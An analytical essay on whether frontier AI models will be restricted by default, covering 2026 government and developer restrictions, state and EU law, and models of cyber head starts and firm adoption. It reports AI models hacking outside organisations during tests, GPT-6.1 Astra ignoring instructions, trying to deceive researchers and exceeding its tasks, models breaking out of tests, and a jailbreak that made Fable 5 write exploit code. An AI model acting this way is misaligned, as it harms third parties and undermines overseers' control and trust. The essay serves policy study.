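# Would the most capable AI models be restricted by default, and would that deter developers from building them?

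## What would it mean to restrict the most capable models, and why would developers care?

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Developers, the companies that train these models, have mostly put them on general release, which means that any paying or registered customer can use them. Exceptions began to appear in 2026, when a US government order led one developer to switch off two models already on sale, and developers delayed others on their own initiative.

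Some people conclude from such cases that the strongest future models will be too dangerous for general use, and that governments or the developers themselves will therefore restrict them. They argue that a developer that foresees this has less reason to pay for training. If they are right, the danger of these models will partly limit their development, but anyone who relies on the argument will misjudge how fast the frontier moves if it is wrong. Whether the argument holds depends largely on when in a model's life the restriction arrives and how much the developer has already spent by then.

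### From training to sale

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The next stage is fine-tuning, in which people score the model's outputs and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The model then goes through internal safety tests and outside audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten US firms that could afford it. The developer spends nearly all of that before any customer pays for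 the model.

A finished model can be useful before it goes on sale. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code, running experiments or helping to build the next model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's stock-market prospectus as basing its core business plan on using models to help build their successors. Unreleased models can also produce notable results. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Anthropic's Claude.

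Developers make money by selling access to their models, charging either by the token (a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes) or by monthly subscription. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure to train models and serve customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The company has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $269 billion over the coming decade for capacity it must pay for even if it doesn't use it. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Amodei has said that "you go bankrupt" if you plan for demand to grow tenfold a year and it grows only fivefold.

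The plainest reason for a developer to care about restrictions is that it has bought computing capacity years ahead on the assumption that it can sell what the capacity produces. Delays matter too, because a model earns well only for a short time before a newer one displaces it. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, which is why Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

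### Where a restriction can fall

The earliest point at which a model can be restricted is the training run. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend). A restriction at this point delays or cancels the model's revenue, but also much of its cost.

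Restrictions could also cover a developer's internal use of a model. A regulator might let a developer train a model but forbid it to use that model for trading on the financial markets, which Ball and Ramakrishnan give as an example of risk arising inside a company. Containment is a milder measure, in which the developer keeps the model inside a secured setting and limits who and what it can reach. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

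Most people think of restrictions as limits on customer access, where a developer may supply a model only to approved customers or for approved uses. The essay *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* describes, for example, a preview period in which the US administration would reportedly approve customers case by case. The developer still earns revenue, but from a smaller market.

A government could separately restrict open weights, the release of a model's numerical parameters so that anyone can run and change it. It could, for example, allow a company to sell access to a model through its own servers but forbid it to post the parameters online. A company that only ever sold access would lose nothing, but the rule would block the main way an open-weight company distributes its models. The case for treating weights separately is that their release is irreversible. As *Increased Compute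 Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out, a developer can keep moderating a service it hosts but loses all control over parameters that others have copied.

The last kind of restriction is recall after release. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the order, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Recall comes at the worst time for a developer, after it has paid to build the model and customers have built products on it.

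The effect of a rule depends on its timing and on whether it targets models, uses or companies. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released the same month. It almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such a threshold may therefore deter one way of building a model while leaving developers free to reach the same capability another way. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a rule that covers any company spending more than a set amount on advanced AI research, for illustration $1 billion a year. A developer could not avoid such a rule by changing how it trains its models, though it could in principle do so by spending less.

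### Three meanings of "by default"

A model is restricted by default if it is not generally released until it passes a test or someone gives permission. People who predict such restrictions can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One meaning of "default" is legal, namely what a developer may do if no official acts. In mid-2026, developers in the United States could generally release their models. The state laws that Amodei lists in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from California, New York and Illinois, require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, but not to get approval before selling. Amodei wants to move towards the way aircraft are regulated, with compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block or reverse a release. By November he was proposing that regulators also be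 able to block training and internal deployment. Licensing, which makes an activity illegal without prior official permission, would go further and reverse the legal default.

A restriction can also come from a company's own policy. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it holds models back when it needs more time and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). An Anthropic spokesman said that the company can slow or withhold a model even when doing so hurts the company. A developer can rewrite its own policy, so this default is less binding than law, but it is also the restriction that a developer is best placed to predict.

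The remaining meaning is a prediction about what will happen if present trends continue. The most striking evidence for it is an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, and the debate includes whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to continue training at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle option, which is to offer access only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. But neither company had announced an end to releases when the Axios story appeared, and OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale only a week earlier.

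### The deterrence argument in four premises

The argument needs all of the following to hold:

1. Governments or developers will restrict the strongest models.
2. Developers expect this before they train.
3. The restriction removes enough of the return to change the decision.
4. Nobody else builds the model instead.

The first three premises together imply that a given developer holds back, but the fourth is needed to conclude that the model stays unbuilt. The four premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, would have to give all four together about a 41% chance.

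Premise 1 would be false if better safeguards let developers sell very strong models without much danger, or if a government feared falling behind more than it feared the models. The premise could also partly fail if a restriction covered only hacking or biology and left the model's other abilities on general release, or if it lasted only a few weeks. The model would still have been restricted, but that would do little to support the deterrence argument.

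Premise 2 depends on the expected restriction, meaning the developer's forecast, before training, of how likely, how long and how strict the restrictions will be. A surprise restriction can cost a developer a lot of money, but it can deter only later training runs, by changing the developer's forecast. The June order probably had that effect. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) asked how investors should value companies that can suddenly lose the right to sell their best products, and the analyst David Linthicum argued in Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these firms should have seen government intervention coming. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that similar actions could recur, but companies list every risk they can think of in such documents. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic had considered the possibility,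 but it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought it was. Premise 2 would be false if developers privately thought restrictions were unlikely, or expected to talk officials out of them.

Premise 3 depends on how much a developer expects to earn under restrictions compared with the cost of the training run, and it fails if enough money would be left over. Approved customers may pay well, and internal deployment may be worth more than sales, particularly if the model speeds up the building of its successor. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the possibility that official alarm works as advertising and increases the price a model can fetch once it reaches the market. The premise is also weaker if the developer must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, because cancelling the run would not save that money. Instead of cancelling, a developer might train later,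 train a smaller model, or leave out the abilities most likely to attract a restriction.

The threat to premise 4 is competition from rivals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because China will not, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The title of an earlier Axios piece, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), refers to a problem in game theory in which each player would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and later cited the competitive cost as a reason for common industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

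Even without a close rival, the premise may hold only for a while. In a simple model by Pilz and colleagues, the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling because chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. Their example is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow as the cost falls. So if the leading developers hold back, they only delay the capability, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind everyone else is.

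### Would deterrence be a good thing?

Whether anyone should want the argument to be true is a separate question. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a deal an externality. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the washing, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if it had to pay.

Frontier models have clearly harmed organisations that were no party to any sale. During 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face, Anthropic that Claude had hacked three organisations, Google that Gemini had hacked three companies, and Meta that its Muse AI had hacked one. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm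 of AI agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His company's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Among the benefits, Amodei lists cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Most of that gain would also go to people who never bought anything from an AI company.

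Suppose a developer expects to spend $5 billion on a model and earn $8 billion. If outsiders can expect $10 billion of harm and $1 billion of benefit, the project leaves society $6 billion worse off, and a restriction that deters it does good. If they can instead expect $1 billion of harm and $10 billion of benefit, the project leaves society $12 billion better off, and the same restriction would prevent that gain. The developer expects the same profit in both cases, and the model is dangerous in both, so neither fact is enough to judge whether deterring the project is wise.

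It also matters whether a restriction covers the stage at which harm occurs. The Anthropic, Google and Meta models broke into other organisations during tests (an outside start-up, Irregular, was running Meta's), so a limit on customer access would have prevented none of these break-ins. If developers who cannot sell a model still train it for internal use, such a limit deprives customers of the benefit and leaves much of the danger in place. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the data scientist Howard (2023) opposed controls on development, arguing that a model can do no harm until someone uses it. The 2026 incidents weaken that argument, since testing is part of development and it harmed outsiders. Howard's stronger objection is that people with full access to a powerful model have a large advantage over those who may use only a limited version. Restricting access keeps that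 advantage inside a few companies, so the restriction itself harms people outside them.

A restriction's effect on society depends on which developers it deters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He runs a company that would lose heavily from a halt, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound. If a restriction deters a careful developer and a careless one trains an equivalent model a few months later, the public is still harmed, probably more than if the careful developer had gone ahead.

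## Which of the strongest models have been restricted so far?

Before April 2026, companies that sold access to their frontier models normally sold the newest one to every customer. On 7 April, Anthropic instead offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, a change that Carvão (2026) noted the next day in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*. By early December, OpenAI and Google had also held models back, and the US government had intervened twice to limit who could use a model. Most of the restricted models that reached general release did so within three weeks. Those that stayed restricted are mainly versions with fewer safeguards against misuse, and customers can buy versions of most of them with more safeguards.

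### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview can find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them, with less human guidance than earlier models needed. Anthropic supplied it through Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia try to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers find them.

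Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) explained that general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Meanwhile, the restriction gave defenders a head start. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Claw Times, the White House opposed wider access that spring, so Anthropic may not have been entirely free to choose how fast to expand.

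OpenAI took a similar approach in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Applicants had to show their credentials and say how they planned to use it (Machine Herald, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier dismissed Anthropic's limits on Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from the investor David Sacks and others in the industry, and signed a narrower version on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Under the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government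 access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permit for releasing a model.

The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partner stage comes after that period. News reports often described the 30 days as the wait before public release. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme, and they intervened against Anthropic after ten days.

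### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, a week after the company wrote that adequate safeguards did not yet exist. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Department of Commerce at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the directive, a private letter, required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

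The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of the Amazon work and found no risk beyond those posed by models already available to the public.

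The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. For a few days, they had this less guarded version while nobody could use Fable 5, the safer one. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

To get the licence requirement lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

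### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that both OpenAI and the administration regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. If they were right, at least one rival had caught up less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, and defenders had a shorter head start than Anthropic had expected.

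OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 customers, whom the government approved one at a time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz (2026), general release began on 9 July, once the administration had approved it. OpenAI had agreed to a White House request. But Anthropic had lost two products to a government order only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business.

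In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this process becoming the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company said it had complied because doing so seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing who got access without any law, process or oversight. Stamos thought holding back American models would help China.

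Anthropic objected to the standard of proof in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so nearly all new releases would stop if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. This is a strong point, because a test that every model fails cannot identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were sound.

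The administration said little in public except that it was working with developers on shared approaches, but there is a reasonable case for what it did. The review scheme in the June order was not ready, so officials worried about a model had to either improvise or let the release go ahead. A release is also hard to undo if an attacker gets to a flaw before the software's owner fixes it. OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, could find bugs in web browsers but could not complete an attack by itself. However, the company conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

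Altman spoke more warmly about the process after it ended, describing a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI addressed them. He also said that a company seeking broad access for a powerful model must be able to stand behind its safety claims. He had a reason to be polite, because he was also discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI at the time.

Most of the critics objected more to the procedure than to the government's power to restrict models. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favours AI safety, called the approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", but he accepted that a government may recall a dangerous model. Anthropic also favours a power to block releases, but wants it to rest on a law with clear and fair rules. If Congress did what these critics asked, restrictions would become more predictable but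 not necessarily rarer.

### Restrictions that developers chose

From September, the developers themselves imposed the main restrictions. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing, then launched it on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", while access to the strongest hacking abilities would stay limited to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to give businesses time to fix their vulnerabilities.

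Astra was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In June, OpenAI had reassured people that GPT-5.6 Sol was below this level. Ten weeks later it released Astra, with stronger protections. A model can therefore cross a developer's danger threshold and still be released with extra safeguards.

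OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, ahead of a launch planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that during internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Vetting customers can reduce the risk that a criminal gets hold of a model, but it does much less to prevent harm from a model that misbehaves when an honest customer uses it. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

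OpenAI also paused some development for two weeks in the summer after two of its models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. It paused training in September and resumed only after it had cut off the models' internet access.

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a shorter time. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that on 30 September Google gave the model to a small group of testers working mainly on cyber defence, and said only that others would get it soon. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

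In November Anthropic again released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is on general release, and vetted security and life-science organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. The separation depends on safeguards such as the classifiers, which Anthropic sets to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Customers seem to lose little outside the risky subjects. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A security researcher would lose much more, because attacking and defending software often require the same skills. Anthropic now also lets security teams apply for advanced hacking abilities in its cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 models.

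This solution works only if the safeguards are good enough. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards could not adequately prevent misuse. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses its newest frontier models to develop stronger ones. That would restrict internal deployment, as the June directive briefly did when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models.

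### How long the restrictions lasted

The table counts from the date on which a restriction began or became public.

| Model and date | Who restricted it | Authority | Who kept access | Time until general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | Own decision | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | None; the better-guarded Fable 5 followed after 63 days |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | OpenAI | Own decision | Vetted security workers | None known; ordinary GPT-5.5 was publicly available |
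| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department from 12 June | Own decision, then export-control directive | Glasswing partners; no customers from 12 to 26 June; then selected US organisations | None; Fable 5 was the general version |
| Claude Fable 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Export-control directive | No customers | 19 days until it returned |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, for the White House | Government request | About 20 approved customers | 13 days |
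| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | Own decision | Selected organisations | Days, by OpenAI's plan; strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | OpenAI | Own decision | No customers | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Google | Own decision | Small group of testers | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Anthropic | Own decision | Vetted security and life-science organisations | None; Fable 5.2 is on general release |
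| Some new Anthropic models, announced end of November | Anthropic | Own decision | Not announced | Waiting for better safeguards |

The table leaves out the Pentagon's ban on its own use of Mythos, which the department reaffirmed on 3 September, because the ban does not stop other customers from buying the model.

The government ordered one restriction and requested another, and developers chose the rest. In both government cases, general customers waited less than three weeks, until the company had satisfied officials about its safeguards. Developers chose all the restrictions that have no end date. Anthropic has kept its Mythos versions from general customers for eight months, although it has sold a Fable version of the same underlying model since June. OpenAI similarly reserves the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for approved users. In all these cases the developer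 could still sell most of what it had built, so they are weak evidence that restriction removes the reason to build. GPT-6.1 Astra and the launches that Anthropic postponed in November are better evidence, because the developer gave up or put off sales of a whole model.

The companies may have acted less freely than "own decision" suggests. After June, every developer knew that the government might intervene if it released a model too early, and a short preview for security firms was an easy way to lower that risk. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the caution in September and October came from concern about intervention and how much from their own test results.

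The durations are also minimums. The table counts from GPT-6 Astra's limited launch, but OpenAI had already delayed the model before then, and Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before selling the model. A model that a developer finished but never announced would not appear in the table, so the public record probably misses some of the strictest restrictions.

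## Would still more capable models be restricted too?

Most of the restrictions in 2026 were short, and developers or officials decided on each one separately. No law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, so they can release one unless someone with the power to object does. Whether stronger models will be restricted therefore depends on how often those people will want to object, and on whether legislators will give them more power or require permission before release.

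### Who can object now

The US has no federal statute written to block the release of an AI model. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked authority to make developers submit their models for vetting, and the June executive order relies on developers to volunteer. Officials based the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country.

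Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this authority plausible. War on the Rocks calls the point unsettled, partly because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls a week later. The directive did take Fable 5 off the market, but the authority behind it might not survive a determined court challenge.

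The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, is another possible legal basis, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training runs and on who held the resulting weights. Requiring such reports is a much weaker measure than blocking a release.

Some critics think the government already runs a permission system without a law. The progressive Center for American Progress called it "de facto licensing", and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) suggested in July that the June order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice (the FDA approves new medicines in the United States). Their description fits the summer better than the autumn, because developers chose the main restrictions from September onwards, and no further government order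 or request like those in June has become public.

Three states have laws specifically for frontier models. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model no later than its release. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

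SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the developer promises there to withhold models above some level of danger, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken that promise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

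New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the final law as combining incident reporting with an oversight office. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the only US law that requires an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. The audits are annual and begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*), so a developer need not wait for one before each release.

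The EU's AI Act gives officials a clearer power to object. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider still decides when to release a model, but can no longer assume that it will stay on the European market.

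### Why they might object more often

So far, models have been restricted mainly because of their hacking ability, which is still growing. Two results with Claude Mythos Preview show why officials took this ability seriously. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. The paper also cites Mozilla, which used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model. An attacker with the same access could have looked for the same flaws.

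Incidents in which models broke out of tests have widened the concern beyond hackers. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and AI safety organisations, asked Senate leaders for binding government standards. They also wanted models to be examined before internal deployment, which none of the restrictions on customer access would provide.

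Voters seem to agree. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans.

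Developers' own policies also suggest that more capable models would be restricted, at least for a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. A stronger model will reach more of these levels. But as with GPT-6 Astra, these policies tend to restrict a model only until its safeguards are ready. These restrictions last long only if safeguards improve more slowly than capability, as happened with the launches Anthropic postponed in November.

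### The case for a head start

Landolt and colleagues give a theoretical reason for restricting a model temporarily. They treat its release as a game between a developer, a defender who maintains software, and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks the defender will have the model before the attacker gets it too. Zero weeks means immediate public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both the defender and the attacker.

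The attacker and defender then race to exploit or patch flaws in the software. The attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance of success. Once a patch ships, about 11% of machines install it each week, however good either side's AI is. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to work out what flaw it repairs. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched.

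The following averages for a single flaw are the sums of the expected times for each step, based on the paper's success rates. They leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

| Who has which model | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10 | 12 |

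Giving both sides the stronger model helps the attacker more. In the full game, where a score of zero would mean no losses, the defender scores −13.22 when both sides have Mythos Preview and −9.47 when the attacker stays on Opus 4.6. An embargo leaves both sides with the old model, so the defender gains no lead. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders a 24-week head start and then release it publicly.

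The success rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody measured them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated each rate from test results and developers' reports while playing five security experts. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates according to how much these simulated experts disagreed, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. But one model playing five roles will probably repeat many of the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is likely larger than the disagreement suggests.

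The length of the head start also depends on how much the developer loses from each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which a limited head start beats both immediate release and an embargo. The 24-week head start is therefore an illustration. The game also has only one developer, so the attacker cannot get an equally strong model elsewhere.

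The reasoning behind the game is more convincing than its numbers. Patching takes more steps than attacking, and AI does little to hurry users who put off an update. An official who accepted this would want some restrictions to last longer than they did in 2026, when general customers got Fable 5 just nine weeks after selected defenders got Mythos Preview. They would have no reason to keep a model from everyone permanently. The argument applies only to dangers that defenders can repair in advance, so it is of little use for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that disobeys its developer.

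### Customers who hold back

Some customers may limit their use of stronger models even if no official restricts them. Choi (2026) calls this a "deployment paradox" in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, because better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. Suppose a hospital gives a capable AI agent access to patient records, billing and scheduling. The agent can do more work than a simple chatbot, but an intruder who takes control of it can also do more damage.

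In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to use AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit depends on the AI's capability (θ), the firm's readiness to use it (μ), and the severity of a breach (λ):

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first two terms are the benefit of using AI, less the cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from a breach, which is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage, and the last is security spending. If λθ is greater than 1, it pays to spend on security until α + d = α√(λθ). Putting that back into the profit equation gives the best level of use:

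α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

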